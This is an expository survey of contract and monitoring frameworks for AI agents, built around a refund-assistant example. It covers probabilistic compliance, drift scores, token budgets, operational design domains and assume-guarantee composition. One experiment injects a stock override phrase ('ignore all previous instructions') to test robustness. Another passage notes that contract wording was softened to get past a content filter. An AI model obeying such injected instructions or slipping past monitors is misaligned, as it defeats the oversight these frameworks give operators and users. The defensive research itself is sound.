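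Since language models vary from run to run, Bhardwaj defines compliance as a probability. At each step t, C_hard(t) and C_soft(t) are the shares of hard and soft constraints that hold. An agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies the contract over a session of length T if, whenever the preconditions hold at the start,

Pr[ C_hard(t) = 1 for every t from 0 to T ] ≥ p

and

Pr[ for every t with C_soft(t) < 1 − δ, there is a t′ from t to min(t + k, T) with C_soft(t′) ≥ 1 − δ ] ≥ p

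p is the required probability, δ is the share of soft constraints that may fail at any one time, and k is the number of steps allowed for recovery.

Suppose the refund assistant has five soft constraints and the shop sets p = 0.95, δ = 0.2 and k = 2. The assistant may break one of the five soft constraints at any time. In a session with soft scores of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the score falls below 0.8 at the third step and returns to 0.8 at the fifth, so the session passes. With k = 1 it would fail. Over many sessions, at least 95% must have no hard violation, and at least 95% must recover from every soft lapse in time. Different sessions may fail the two conditions, so the shop can count on only 90% of sessions meeting both.

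The soft condition limits how long each lapse lasts but not how many lapses occur. An assistant that is rude in every other reply recovers within one step each time, so it passes as long as its last reply is polite.

Bhardwaj justifies the recovery window with a calculation. If an agent keeps all its constraints with probability 0.99 at each step, independently of the other steps, its probability of completing 100 steps without a lapse is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. If recovery succeeds after 95% of lapses, the probability that every lapse gets corrected is at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.95. The improvement depends heavily on the recovery rate. For one model, Bhardwaj later measured a rate of 17%, which on the same assumptions would lower that probability to about 0.43.

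The framework also includes a drift score, meant to show an agent's behaviour moving away from its contract over a long session:

D(t) = w_c × (1 − C(t)) + w_d × JSD(P_obs(t), P_ref)

C(t) is the weighted share of all constraints that hold. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for two identical probability distributions and 1 for two that do not overlap. Here it compares the agent's recent mix of actions with that of a compliant reference session. This second term should give early warning, since an agent may start to act unusually before it breaks any rule. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives default weights of 0.6 and 0.4. It publishes formulas that the first paper withheld under a patent claim, which has since been withdrawn.

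With those weights, the warning would be weak. If the refund assistant normally passes 20% of cases to a person and pays the rest, and then stops passing on any, the divergence is 0.108, which adds 0.043 to the score. Breaking one of twelve equally weighted constraints adds 0.05.

Bhardwaj proves that drift stays bounded on average, at α/γ, where α is the agent's natural drift rate and γ is the strength with which enforcement pulls it back. The proof uses standard mathematics for a well-known random process and assumes that enforcement pulls harder the further the agent has strayed. Experiments are needed to test whether this assumption holds for language models.

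### The experiments

Bhardwaj ran 1,980 sessions in four experiments for less than $15 in total. In the main experiment, seven language models each did ten financial-advice tasks, three times with a contract and three times without, in six-turn sessions. With the contract, the model's prompt contained all the rules, a monitor checked each turn, and a soft violation led to one request for a better reply. Without it, the model received only the task's context. In both conditions another language model, GPT-4o mini, judged each turn against the same twelve constraints. The table gives the average share of constraints that held for three of the models and for all seven.

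| Model | Hard, with contract | Hard, without | Soft, with contract | Soft, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.831 | 1.000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.946 | 0.914 | 0.819 | 0.970 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.882 | 0.838 | 0.810 | 0.987 |
| Mean of all seven | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.829 | 0.982 |

Models with a contract broke more of the soft rules, with 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session against at most 0.3 in sessions without one. Bhardwaj calls this a "transparency effect" and compares it to a new test suite, which reveals bugs that were there already. That explanation does not fit the design, because the same evaluator checked the sessions without a contract and should have found any violations there too. Either the contract made the models behave worse, or the evaluation somehow differed between the two conditions.

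In GPT-5.2's sessions, one soft constraint seems to have failed on every turn whenever the contract was in force. Each session had six turns, and the mean of 6.07 soft violations and the reported effect size are exactly what 28 sessions with six violations and two with seven would produce. Occasional failures would make the counts vary much more. The published figures can't show which constraint it was.

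Terms such as "prohibited" in the contract's rules also set off the hosting platform's content filter, which blocked 40% to 60% of legitimate sessions. Bhardwaj had to soften the wording and switch to a less restrictive filter.

Hard constraints provide better evidence that a contract can help. Compliance improved significantly for Mistral Large 3 and Claude Opus 4.6, the two models with the most room to improve. But the hard score is the average share of constraints met, which is different from p, and Bhardwaj does not estimate p. Mistral Large 3 averaged 4.23 hard violations per session under contract, and one is enough for a breach, so a score of 0.88 is compatible with a p of zero.

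GPT-5.2 kept every hard constraint in all 30 contracted sessions. If the sessions count as independent draws, this result supports p ≥ 0.90 with 95% confidence, because an agent with p = 0.90 would complete 30 sessions without a hard violation only about 4% of the time. Bhardwaj recommends a p of at least 0.99 for safety-critical uses, which would take 299 sessions without a hard violation to show with the same confidence.

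A second experiment doubled the sessions to twelve turns to test whether drift levels off as the theory predicts. For GPT-5.2, the drift score stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then climbed to 0.169 by the twelfth. Bhardwaj describes this as bounded because it stayed below the alert threshold, but the score doubled over the last four turns, so it had not levelled off. The early-warning term also seems to have contributed nothing to the drift scores in the main experiment, since for all seven models the reported drift equals the average of the hard and soft shortfalls, to within rounding.

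A third experiment added an attack, such as an instruction to ignore all previous instructions, at the third turn of each session. After the attack, hard compliance under contract never fell below 0.911 and was perfect in six of the twelve combinations of model and attack. The results table has no hard compliance scores for sessions without a contract, so the models' own training may explain the high compliance.

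In the last experiment, Bhardwaj removed parts of the contract in turn. Removing recovery lowered a combined reliability index by about 0.21. The paper presents this drop as recovery's contribution, but the index probably fell because recovery success is one of its components. For all four models, the number of soft violations was the same to two decimal places with and without recovery (6.07, 6.67, 3.97 and 6.83). Separate runs of a language model are unlikely to match so closely, and if recovery had improved the replies, removing it should have raised these numbers.

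The paper's definitions are therefore more useful than its experiments. A shop can use them to write a contract and test it on its own sessions, but the experiments provide little evidence that doing so will improve behaviour.

### Easy properties and changing messages

A system may also score high on a contract only because the contract requires little. Bhardwaj warns that a few shallow constraints can create a false sense of security. People who write contracts tend to choose conditions that a program can read, such as `tone_score >= 0.7`. The score usually comes from another model, so the condition constrains that model's output and is only as good as the model. The framework's benchmark has a similar limitation. The monitoring software found every violation in 200 invented sessions, but the session records already included facts such as whether a reply disclosed personal data. Bhardwaj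 acknowledges that this tests whether the software applies its rules correctly, not whether anything would detect the disclosure in a real conversation.

The shop's list of credentials has a similar gap. A decision model that offered €5 for every fault would satisfy all four lines. The order number would be right as often as before, rewording would not change the decision, and no payment would need approval. To catch this, the shop would have to ask staff whether the amounts in a sample of cases were fair. Fairness is the property customers care about, but it takes the most work to measure, and staff will sometimes disagree about it.

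Even a rate that measures the right thing depends on the messages used to measure it. Suppose the reading model finds the right order for 98% of customers with one order and 80% of those with several. In May, 95% of the messages came from customers with one order, so the overall rate was 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 80%, or about 97%. After a big sale, half the messages come from customers with several orders, and the rate falls to 89%, although the model has not changed and the May count was correct.

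If the shop recorded the two rates separately, it could recalculate whenever the mix shifts, provided each rate stays the same within its group. It has no rate for kinds of message that never appeared in May, such as complaints in Dutch, so its promise needs a context condition that excludes them.

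## Control parameters and context conditions

The caller sets a control parameter, such as the number of order lookups the assistant may make, whereas a context condition has to be true of the world or the data. One such condition is that a message is in a language the promise covers. The shop can exclude complaints in Dutch from its promise, but it cannot stop customers from writing them. The caller can replace a bad parameter value, but if a context condition fails, the caller can only notice this and then stop, pass the case to a person or rely on a weaker promise.

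A confidence threshold is harder to classify. Suppose the reading model gives each order number a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the shop accepts scores of 0.8 and above and sends the other messages to staff. The shop chose 0.8 using last year's messages, when 5% came from customers with several orders. After the big sale, half of the messages come from such customers.

| Messages | Accepted at 0.8 | Right order, among those accepted |
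|---|---|---|
| From customers with one order | 95% | 99% |
| From customers with several orders | 70% | 88% |
| All, with last year's mix | 93.8% | 98.6% |
| All, after the sale | 82.5% | 94.3% |

The error rate among accepted messages has risen from 1.4% to 5.7%, and the share of messages sent to staff has almost tripled, although the threshold has not changed. The threshold is still a parameter, because the shop can change it. But the shop's knowledge of how a threshold of 0.8 performs comes from one mix of messages, so the contract should include a context condition. It should state that at 0.8, about 1.4% of accepted order numbers are wrong, provided that at most 5% of messages come from customers with several orders.

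Better calibrated scores would make the setting less fragile. Scores are calibrated if 80% of the replies scored 0.8 are right, 90% of those scored 0.9, and so on. If they are calibrated separately for customers with one order and customers with several, the expected accuracy of accepted replies is at least 80% under any mix of the two. Calibration on all messages together does not ensure this, because overconfident scores for a small group barely affect the overall calibration.

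### What the caller can set

Sampling settings control how a language model picks each token. The best known is temperature: higher values make unlikely tokens more likely to be picked, and at zero the model always picks the likeliest token. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* points out that replies to the same message still vary at zero, because of rounding and the way servers group requests, though programmers often choose zero expecting identical replies. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, in double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server may add in a different order when it processes a request alongside different requests, and if two tokens are almost equally likely, the difference in rounding can change which one the model picks. The effect of temperature therefore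 also depends on what other customers are sending to the server.

The model version is a control parameter only if the supplier lets customers choose a version and keeps it available. If the supplier replaces the model without changing its name, the version becomes a context condition that the shop has to monitor.

A list of permitted tools limits what a model can do, as long as code outside the model enforces the list. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* adds a rule that when one model delegates work to another, the second may do only what both the first model and the original caller may do. If the decision model may propose refunds but not pay them, no model it hands a case to may pay them either.

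### Budgets that models can pass on

Budgets need a similar rule. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, start from a reported incident in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. The framework has almost the same name as Bhardwaj's *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, but it mainly governs how much an agent may consume. A contract has seven parts:

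C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ)

- I and O specify the input and output, including their formats and a minimum quality for the output.
- S lists the agent's permitted skills, including tools. The reading model might be able to search orders but not pay refunds.
- R sets a budget for each resource, such as 10,000 tokens and five order lookups.
- T gives a starting time and a maximum duration.
- Φ contains success criteria with weights. The agent succeeds when the weights of the criteria it meets add up to a set threshold.
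- Ψ lists events that end the contract whether or not the agent has succeeded, such as an exhausted budget or a cancellation.

S, R and T are control parameters. The term I comes closest to a context condition, but it covers only what the agent receives. It could require a message to contain text, but not require this month's messages to resemble last month's. Conditions that must always hold do not belong in Φ, because it is a weighted sum and an agent can make up for one unmet criterion with others. The definitions also conflict when an agent makes all five of its permitted lookups, since it satisfies R but the rule for ending contracts classes it as a violator.

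When an agent delegates work, the budgets it hands out may not add up to more than its own. For each resource with a total budget B, the shares b₁, b₂, … must satisfy

b₁ + b₂ + … ≤ B

Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10% to 15% as a reserve and returning whatever an agent doesn't use to a common pool. With 10,000 tokens and a reserve of 1,000, the refund assistant could give 6,000 to the reading model and 3,000 to the decision model. If the reading model finishes after using 4,000, the pool contains 3,000 tokens, which the decision model may draw on if it runs short.

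Limiting the agents' shares of the budget limits total consumption only if every agent stays within its share. Suppliers report token use after a call has finished, so a monitor can block the next call but cannot stop a long call from exceeding the budget. To prevent this, the caller can cap the length of each reply and skip any call that might exceed the remaining budget. This works if the cap also covers the model's hidden reasoning, though some of the budget will go unused.

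Ye and Tan ran four experiments with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite. In the largest, one agent wrote code and another reviewed it for 70 programming problems. The pair was limited to 50,000 tokens and three rounds with a contract, and to six rounds with no token limit without one. The contract cut average token use from 34,606 to 3,461, but the share of problems solved also fell, from 60.0% to 52.9%. The drop is not statistically significant, though 70 problems could easily be too few to detect a real loss of that size.

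The token budget cannot explain the saving, because no run under contract reached the 50,000-token limit. The variance in token use across these runs was 10.1 million, and a single run at the limit would have raised it above 30 million. The saving must have come from the limits on rounds and calls, or from the prompts, which showed only the agents under contract how much they had left.

Another experiment tested delegation on 50 research topics, with three agents sharing 100,000 tokens. The reported count of zero violations covers the shares allotted to the agents, which the software adds up before work starts, rather than the tokens they used. In one run, an agent allotted 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it. Report quality varied much less across runs with contracts than across runs without them, mainly because one run without a contract failed badly. In a small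 test on 24 crisis messages, contracts reduced token use by 23% with no detectable loss of quality. One agent without a contract kept evaluating its work and never submitted anything.

The last experiment compared three settings on 50 logic puzzles.

| Mode | Reasoning effort | Time limit | Right | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | None | 30 seconds | 70% | 26% |
| Economical | Low | 60 seconds | 76% | 14% |
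| Balanced | Medium | 90 seconds | 86% | 10% |

Ye and Tan present this as a trade-off between quality and resources. But if timeouts count as failures, the model gave a wrong answer to only 4% of the puzzles in both the urgent and the balanced mode, and timeouts account for the whole gap between them. Because effort and time limit changed together, the experiment can't show what more reasoning would achieve by itself. But it does show that a caller can get more right answers by choosing a looser setting, at least when the supplier's servers are as busy as they were during the experiment.

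### Declaring the surroundings

*Towards an Interface Description Template for Reusing AI-enabled Systems* (Shadab and Salado, 2020) is an early attempt to document such information. Engineers describe ordinary parts in an interface control document, which lists the energy a part needs, its data formats and the environment it can withstand. Shadab and Salado asked what this document should add for a component with AI, so that engineers could judge whether the component would work in a system it wasn't designed for. They included the contents of Google's model cards, short documents describing a trained model's intended use, data and test results. They added entries such as sensitivity, noise handling, rules for interacting with people, and concept drift, which occurs when new data no longer fit a model built on old data.

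The template is based on two useful observations. A learned component in the wrong context may keep producing outputs instead of failing visibly. The rest of the system is also part of a component's context, because it filters and transforms inputs from the environment before they reach the component. For example, the decision model receives only the reading model's interpretation of a customer's message. But the template was unfinished and had not been evaluated, and most of its entries are headings without units or permitted values. An entry such as "Sensitivity level" may remind an engineer to ask a question, but a program could not check the answer.

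Developers of self-driving cars declare context as an operational design domain, the set of conditions under which an automated system is meant to work. The standard definition in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) covers restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, as well as traffic or road features that must be present or absent.

Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) defines a domain covering a mapped area of California. The domain includes all road types, speed limits and hours, and all rain and fog, but excludes driverless operation when snow or ice has widely accumulated on the road. A separate entry covers operating parameters, which Waymo may change at any time, for example by restricting service at certain hours or near certain road features. If a car meets conditions outside these parameters, it should bring itself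 to a "minimal risk condition", such as a safe stop.

In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from freeways. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026), three of them had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, after similar incidents in May. Waymo's statement has entries for roads, speed, weather, time and area, but none for roadworks. Excluding only freeways with active roadworks would have been narrower, but it would have relied on the cars to recognise the roadworks, which they had just failed to do. A context condition offers little protection if only the component at fault can check it, whereas anyone can check on a map whether a road is a freeway.

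When a component leaves its domain, every component that relies on it is affected. *Position* (2026), a paper on safety guarantees for agents built on language models, holds that all later guarantees then lapse, even if the machine is physically capable of the task. For example, a hospital robot may be able to drive down a crowded corridor at an hour when the hospital forbids it. Context can also limit a parameter, as with the badly lit corridor in the paper, which the robot may enter only below a maximum speed. Similarly, the shop could require a score of 0.95 instead of 0.8 for customers with several orders.

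*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) extended operational design domains beyond driving. Khlaaf argues that a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess its risks without knowing how it will be used. Each deployment should therefore declare its application, its users, the routes through which harm could arise, the protected characteristics of the people affected and the assets at stake. These categories help people list hazards before release. Most are too broad for a program to check on each message, but they can still improve a contract. For example, Khlaaf includes language among the protected characteristics, so a condition that excludes Dutch messages also excludes Dutch-speaking customers, and the shop needs a person to deal with their complaints.

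### A guarantee for each situation

A component may work in fog and at dusk but not in fog at dusk. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving the whole domain from recorded data, which can capture such dependencies between conditions. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) instead divides a domain defined by engineers into situations, one for every combination of conditions such as weather and time of day, and gives the component a separate guarantee for each situation.

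Each guarantee includes a measure of how much evidence supports it. If a component has succeeded r times and failed s times in a situation, its uncertainty u and expected success rate E are

u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

E = r / (r + s + 2) + a × u

where a is the success rate that engineers assume before they have any evidence, here 0.5. With no observations, u is 1 and E is 0.5. As observations accumulate, u shrinks and the assumption matters less.

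Herd and colleagues tested the method on a program that detects objects in photographs of traffic. These are the results for people, from 10,000 photographs that the developers had not used for training:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Uncertainty | Expected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.0001 | 0.653 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.0005 | 0.650 |
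| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.005 | 0.581 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.083 | 0.250 |

Anyone relying on the pooled figure would expect the program to find about two in three people on a foggy morning, but it found 5 of 22. Herd and colleagues recommend more testing in this case because the uncertainty is high. If the 22 results were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 8% to 45%, which would already show a serious weakness. But more testing is sensible because the results may come from only a few photographs, each with several people hidden by the same fog. Changing a from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the foggy estimate from 0.217 to 0.283 and leaves the clear one almost unchanged.

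CUBICS also combines the guarantees into one overall figure, weighting each situation by how often it occurs. For people, the result is again 0.653, because the weights come from the same photographs, but the uncertainty is 21 times the pooled value. The combined and pooled rates would differ if the car moved to a foggier city and the engineers updated the weights. When the situation is uncertain, the system divides the evidence according to the probability of each situation. For example, a failure with an 80% chance of having occurred in rain and a 20% chance of having occurred in dry weather counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 in dry weather.

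The shop could apply the same formulas to its sample of 100 messages from May. If the reading model was right for 93 of 95 customers with one order and for 4 of 5 with several, the expected rates are 0.97 and 0.71, with uncertainties of 0.02 and 0.29. The sample looked adequate for the overall rate, but it contains almost no evidence about customers with several orders, who matter most after the sale.

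The number of situations grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions with three values each give 59,049 combinations, most of which would have little or no data. CUBICS never discounts old observations, so the guarantee for a component that has recently got worse still partly reflects its earlier performance. CUBICS also gives no guarantee for situations nobody foresaw, and it covers only single components. Herd and colleagues suggest that a detector's guarantee could support the assumptions of the car's route planner, as in assume-guarantee reasoning, but they leave this for future work.

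### Seam contracts

Even a careful guarantee is of little use if the next component receives only a bare label. Schuler, in *Architecting Self-Adaptive Systems with Learned and Symbolic Components*, proposes a "seam contract" for the point where ordinary code starts to treat a model's output as a fact, a constraint or an action. It has four elements, shown here for an order number on its way from the reading model to the rest of the refund assistant:

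- A typed boundary object contains the output and information about it, such as the order number, its score, the model version and the age of the order record.
- A versioned constraint bundle contains the rules in force. Version 7 might require a score of at least 0.8 and a record no more than 15 minutes old.
- A runtime monitor compares each object with the bundle and triggers a fallback, such as passing the message to staff, if a rule fails.
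- A decision trace records the version of the bundle, the constraints checked, the evidence and the result.

Nobody has evaluated this design yet. Schuler still has to build the planned software, seamKIT, and try it on a simulated system that turns perception into decisions and on a language model assistant. The plan is to compare it with ordinary data formats and hand-written checks, which is the right comparison because a competent programmer might already write most of these checks.

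The most useful part of the design is its distinction between conditions that a monitor can check immediately and those that need statistics, past records or tests outside the running system. Freshness (whether data are recent enough for their purpose) is easy to check when the data have a timestamp. Checking conditions on the distribution of inputs (how often each kind occurs) requires many messages. Checking calibration also requires many messages, and someone must find out the right answers.

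| Context condition | What a check needs |
|---|---|
| The order record is at most 15 minutes old | A timestamp and a clock |
| This customer has only one order | One lookup |
| At most 5% of messages come from customers with several orders | A few hundred recent messages |
| The scores are calibrated | A few hundred recent messages, with the right order for each |

An earlier paper blurred this line. Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola (2026), in *Beyond Monolithic Models*, described a seam φ as a function

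φ: T_in × C⁽ᵛ⁾ → T_out × Status × Trace

The function takes an incoming object and version v of the constraints, and returns an outgoing object, a status and a trace. Schuler and colleagues suggested that a seam could validate properties such as limits on calibration error, but as written, the function receives one object and no history. It could confirm that the model has a declared limit, but not that the limit holds, because one wrong answer doesn't show that a confidence score of 0.9 was miscalibrated.

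Statistical checks also take time to detect a change. For example, a monitor might count customers with several orders in batches of 200 messages and raise an alarm when the count reaches 20. If 5% of customers have several orders, about 1 batch in 370 triggers a false alarm. After the sale, their share is half, so the alarm comes after about 40 messages. By then the assistant has accepted about 14 order numbers from these customers, of which one or two are probably wrong.

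Making the guarantee depend on the situation, as CUBICS does, can avoid this delay. Detecting a change in the mix takes dozens of messages, but the shop can find out that a customer has several orders with one lookup, so it can apply the stricter threshold from the first message after the sale. It still needs labelled messages from such customers to choose that threshold.

### Missing evidence is not a verified negative

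A lookup can also fail. The customer who paid €60 for a kettle has already been refunded €20 because it leaks, and now complains about the same leak again. The decision model proposes another €20, and the assistant looks up earlier refunds on the order. The database does not respond in time, and the connecting code replaces the missing result with an empty list, so the assistant finds no earlier refund and pays again. The payment service accepts the call because €40 of the price is still refundable. Its contract holds even though the shop has paid twice for one fault.

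To prevent such errors, *Agentic Behavior Engineering* requires the system to label every required piece of evidence with one of four statuses.

| Status | Meaning | Earlier refunds on the kettle order |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The lookup returned a value | €20 for a leak |
| Empty match | The lookup worked and found nothing | No refunds on record |
| Lookup error | The lookup failed | No answer within two seconds |
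| Stale | The value is older than the contract allows | A copy from last night |

If any required item is unresolved, the assistant must name it and either abstain or pass the case to a person. After the timeout, it could tell the customer that it cannot check earlier refunds at the moment. It must never convert an error into zero, "false" or an empty list.

The paper illustrates the rule with a small program that allocates electrical power to data centres and uses no language model. In one case, customers need 600 kilowatts, one site has 400 available and the other site's record is missing. A version that treated the missing record as zero reported a shortage of 200 kilowatts. A version that checked the status reported insufficient evidence and named the site. When the record contained a zero, both versions correctly reported the shortage. The example shows that distinguishing a missing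 record from a zero is easy to program, but it does not measure how often real systems get this wrong.

Applied strictly, the rule would prevent the shop from ever paying a first refund, because an order without earlier refunds always produces an empty match. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* therefore lets the contract specify whether an empty match counts as a verified negative, depending on how completely the source covers the facts. An empty match proves that there was no refund if the payment service records every refund before it sends the money and refunds happen in no other way, but not if staff at a shop counter also give cash refunds and enter them on Fridays. The completeness of the record is also a context condition, and the shop has to ask the people who handle refunds about it, because a lookup in the record can't reveal what is missing.

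## Combining contracts by assume-guarantee reasoning

The refund assistant's decision model needs an order number that exists and belongs to the customer, and the reading model, together with its check, supplies one. Assume-guarantee reasoning is a way to match what some parts guarantee with what others need, and to work out what the assembled system guarantees and what it still needs from outside. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) sets out the general theory, mainly for companies that build cars, aircraft and electronics from suppliers' parts. These companies often discover mismatches only when they put the parts together, which is late and expensive. In market research from 2008 that the paper reprints, 63% of integration and testing tasks in the car industry ran late.

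### Contracts as sets of behaviours

A behaviour records the value of every variable at every moment of one run. For the refund assistant, it includes the customer's message, the order number, the fault, the proposed amount and the payment. The theory starts from the set of all conceivable behaviours, including those in which the shop refunds far more than the customer paid.

A property is the subset of behaviours that meet some criterion, such as "the proposal is at most €200". A component is also a subset, namely the behaviours that can occur when it is present. A decision model that never proposes more than €200 rules out every behaviour with a larger proposal, but does not restrict the customer's message. When two components work together, only the behaviours that both allow can occur, so connecting them means intersecting their sets.

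A contract is a pair of properties (A, G), the assumptions and the guarantees. In the compact version of the theory that Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023), in *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, give, a component M implements the contract if

M ∩ A ⊆ G

In words, every behaviour of M that satisfies the assumptions also satisfies the guarantees. If the assumptions fail, the contract does not constrain the component. Two contracts with the same assumptions A therefore have the same implementations if their guarantees differ only on behaviours outside A. Adding all behaviours outside A to the guarantee, which becomes G ∪ ¬A, gives these contracts a single form. A contract in this form is called saturated, and its guarantee means "if A, then G".

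### When one part may replace another

A saturated contract (A′, G′) refines another, (A, G), if

A′ ⊇ A and G′ ⊆ G

This is the rule for safe replacement, under which the new part may require no more than the old one and must guarantee at least as much. Suppose the decision model's contract caps proposals at €200, and a supplier offers a model whose contract has the same assumptions but a cap of €150. Every behaviour that keeps proposals within €150 also keeps them within €200, so the new contract refines the old one.

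A new reading model that accepts only English messages does not refine the old one, which accepts messages in any language. A behaviour that begins with a Dutch message satisfies the old assumptions but not the new ones, so A′ does not contain A, however well the new model reads English. The shop could still use the new model if it added a component to guarantee the missing assumption, such as a filter that sends Dutch messages to staff.

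Comparing guarantees before saturating them can give the wrong answer. Suppose the old decision model's contract assumes that an order costs at most €500 and guarantees a refund of at most €200. The new model's contract covers orders of any price, keeps the €200 limit for orders up to €500, and allows refunds of up to €1,000 on the rest. The new contract refines the old one, because the old saturated guarantee allows any refund on orders above €500. Without saturation, a €900 refund on a €2,000 order would seem to break the old guarantee.

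Refinement preserves only the properties stated in the contract. A customer whose €180 coffee machine arrived broken would get a smaller refund under the lower cap of €150, but the old contract never guaranteed a full refund.

### Composing the refund assistant

For two saturated contracts, the composition has these guarantees and assumptions:

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

The combined guarantee is that both parts meet their own guarantees. The assumption needs a second term because A₁ ∩ A₂ alone would require the environment to provide things that the parts provide for each other. The second term removes these requirements by adding every behaviour in which a part violates its own guarantee. These behaviours can be added because they cannot occur as long as the parts implement their contracts.

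Four statements are enough to try this on the two models, each with a few lines of checking code around it:

- L: the customer has logged in to their own account.
- V: any order number that reaches the decision model exists and belongs to the customer.
- K: the record of earlier refunds is complete, and nobody else refunds the order before this payment goes through.
- B: any proposed amount is above zero and no more than what is left to refund on the order.

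The reading model's contract is (L, V), because its check requires the customer's identity. The decision model's contract is (V and K, B). The saturated guarantees are "V, or not L" and "B, or not V, or not K". The composed assumption holds whenever L, V and K are all true or either saturated guarantee fails.

V is internal to the system, so the outside world cannot control it. We therefore need to find the combinations of L and K that satisfy the composed assumption whether V is true or not.

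| Outside world | If V is true | If V is false |
|---|---|---|
| L and K hold | Every assumption holds | The reading model has broken its guarantee, so the second term covers this case |
| L holds, K fails | The decision model's assumption fails and no part has broken a guarantee | Covered by the second term |
| L fails | V may hold by luck | Both parts' assumptions fail and no part has broken a guarantee |

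Only the first row is safe in both columns. The outside world must therefore supply L and K, but it need not supply V, because the reading model guarantees it. Given L and K, the first contract yields V, and then the second yields B. The pair therefore guarantees V and B whenever the customer is logged in and the refund record is reliable. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) describes the general method for removing an internal variable as finding a formula that omits the variable and still implies the original in its context.

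The payment service fits in the same way, since V and B satisfy its precondition and K ensures that B is still true when the money moves. The formula extends to any number of parts, and *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) does this by intersecting all the assumptions and all the guarantees.

Writing K down makes it easier to notice that the shop's own assistant can break this assumption by running twice, because "outside" means outside this one run. If a customer sends the same complaint from two browser tabs, two runs may both find €40 left on the kettle and both propose €40. The payment service then rejects the second call because it breaks the precondition.

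Incer and colleagues state that composition also preserves refinement, meaning that replacing a part with one that refines it produces a system that refines the original. The supplier of the €150 model therefore never has to see the reading model.

### Assumptions that run in a circle

The refund derivation works from left to right, but many systems have loops. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (Damera, Matheu and Baras, 2026) describes a warehouse robot with such a loop. Its perception component reports people's positions accurately only while the robot turns slowly, because faster turns misalign the camera image and the laser scan. The controller relies on those positions to decide how fast to turn.

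Suppose the perception contract is "if the robot turns slowly, positions are accurate", and the controller's is "if positions are accurate, the robot turns slowly". Each contract guarantees what the other assumes, but together they do not ensure that the robot always turns slowly or that positions are always accurate. A robot that spins fast with inaccurate positions satisfies both contracts, because both assumptions are false and so neither guarantee has to hold.

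The composition formula avoids this mistake. The composed assumption excludes exactly the behaviours in which both statements are false. Nothing in the environment can rule out those behaviours, so the circular reasoning leaves an assumption that nobody can discharge.

Adding time to the contracts can remove the circularity. Suppose perception guarantees that a reading is accurate if the robot has turned slowly up to that moment, and the controller guarantees that its next command is slow if all readings so far have been accurate. If the robot starts from a standstill, the first reading is accurate, so the first command is slow, so the second reading is accurate, and so on. The outside world then has to satisfy only one assumption, that the robot starts from a standstill.

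This argument works for rules about what must never happen, because any violation has a first moment, when one part must have broken its promise. It fails for promises that something will eventually happen. Suppose staff promise to approve a case once the assistant has sent a summary, and the assistant promises to send the summary once staff have approved the case. Each can then wait for ever for the other without breaking its promise.

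### Working out what a missing part must do

Designers often have every part but one, and need a contract for the last. The theory answers this with the quotient. If the system must meet (A, G) and the existing parts meet (A′, G′), both saturated, the missing part's contract is

(A ∩ G′, (G ∩ A′) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G′))

The missing part may assume whatever the system may assume and whatever the existing parts guarantee. It must deliver the system's guarantee and keep the existing parts' assumptions true. This is the least demanding contract that ensures the combined parts satisfy the system's contract.

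*Pacti* (2023), which presents a software tool for such calculations, gives a numerical example of finding a missing part. The system receives a number i of at most 1 and must output at most 2i + 1. An existing part accepts i up to 2 and outputs some o of at most 2i. A missing part that accepts any o up to 2 and outputs at most o + 1 works. Since i is at most 1, o is at most 2, and the final output is at most 2i + 1.

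People tend to forget the term A′. In the warehouse, the robot must cross the floor and stop at a dock while staying 0.40 metres from a worker. Damera and colleagues consider an engineer who describes only that mission when asking a language model to write the controller. The program may do everything the prompt asked and still turn too fast for the perception component. Unit tests will not reveal this if they replace perception with an ideal stand-in, because the stand-in is accurate at any speed. Damera and colleagues therefore compute the controller's requirement from the contracts of the neighbouring components and give that to the language model.

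They also warn against overestimating the precision of a neighbour's guarantee. Suppose perception reports the worker 0.50 metres away, with an error of up to 0.05 metres, and since then the robot and the worker may have moved 0.04 and 0.06 metres towards each other. The real distance could be as little as 0.35 metres, so a controller that compares the reported distance with a 0.40-metre minimum could miss a breach. The requirement has to include a margin for the measurement error and for each movement.

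### When the missing part is a neural network

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, leave the perception network out of their analysis because such networks usually have no specification. From the rest of the system, they compute the weakest assumption, which is the least demanding condition on the network's outputs that keeps the whole system safe. Their case study is a system that guides an aircraft along a taxiway using a network that processes camera images.

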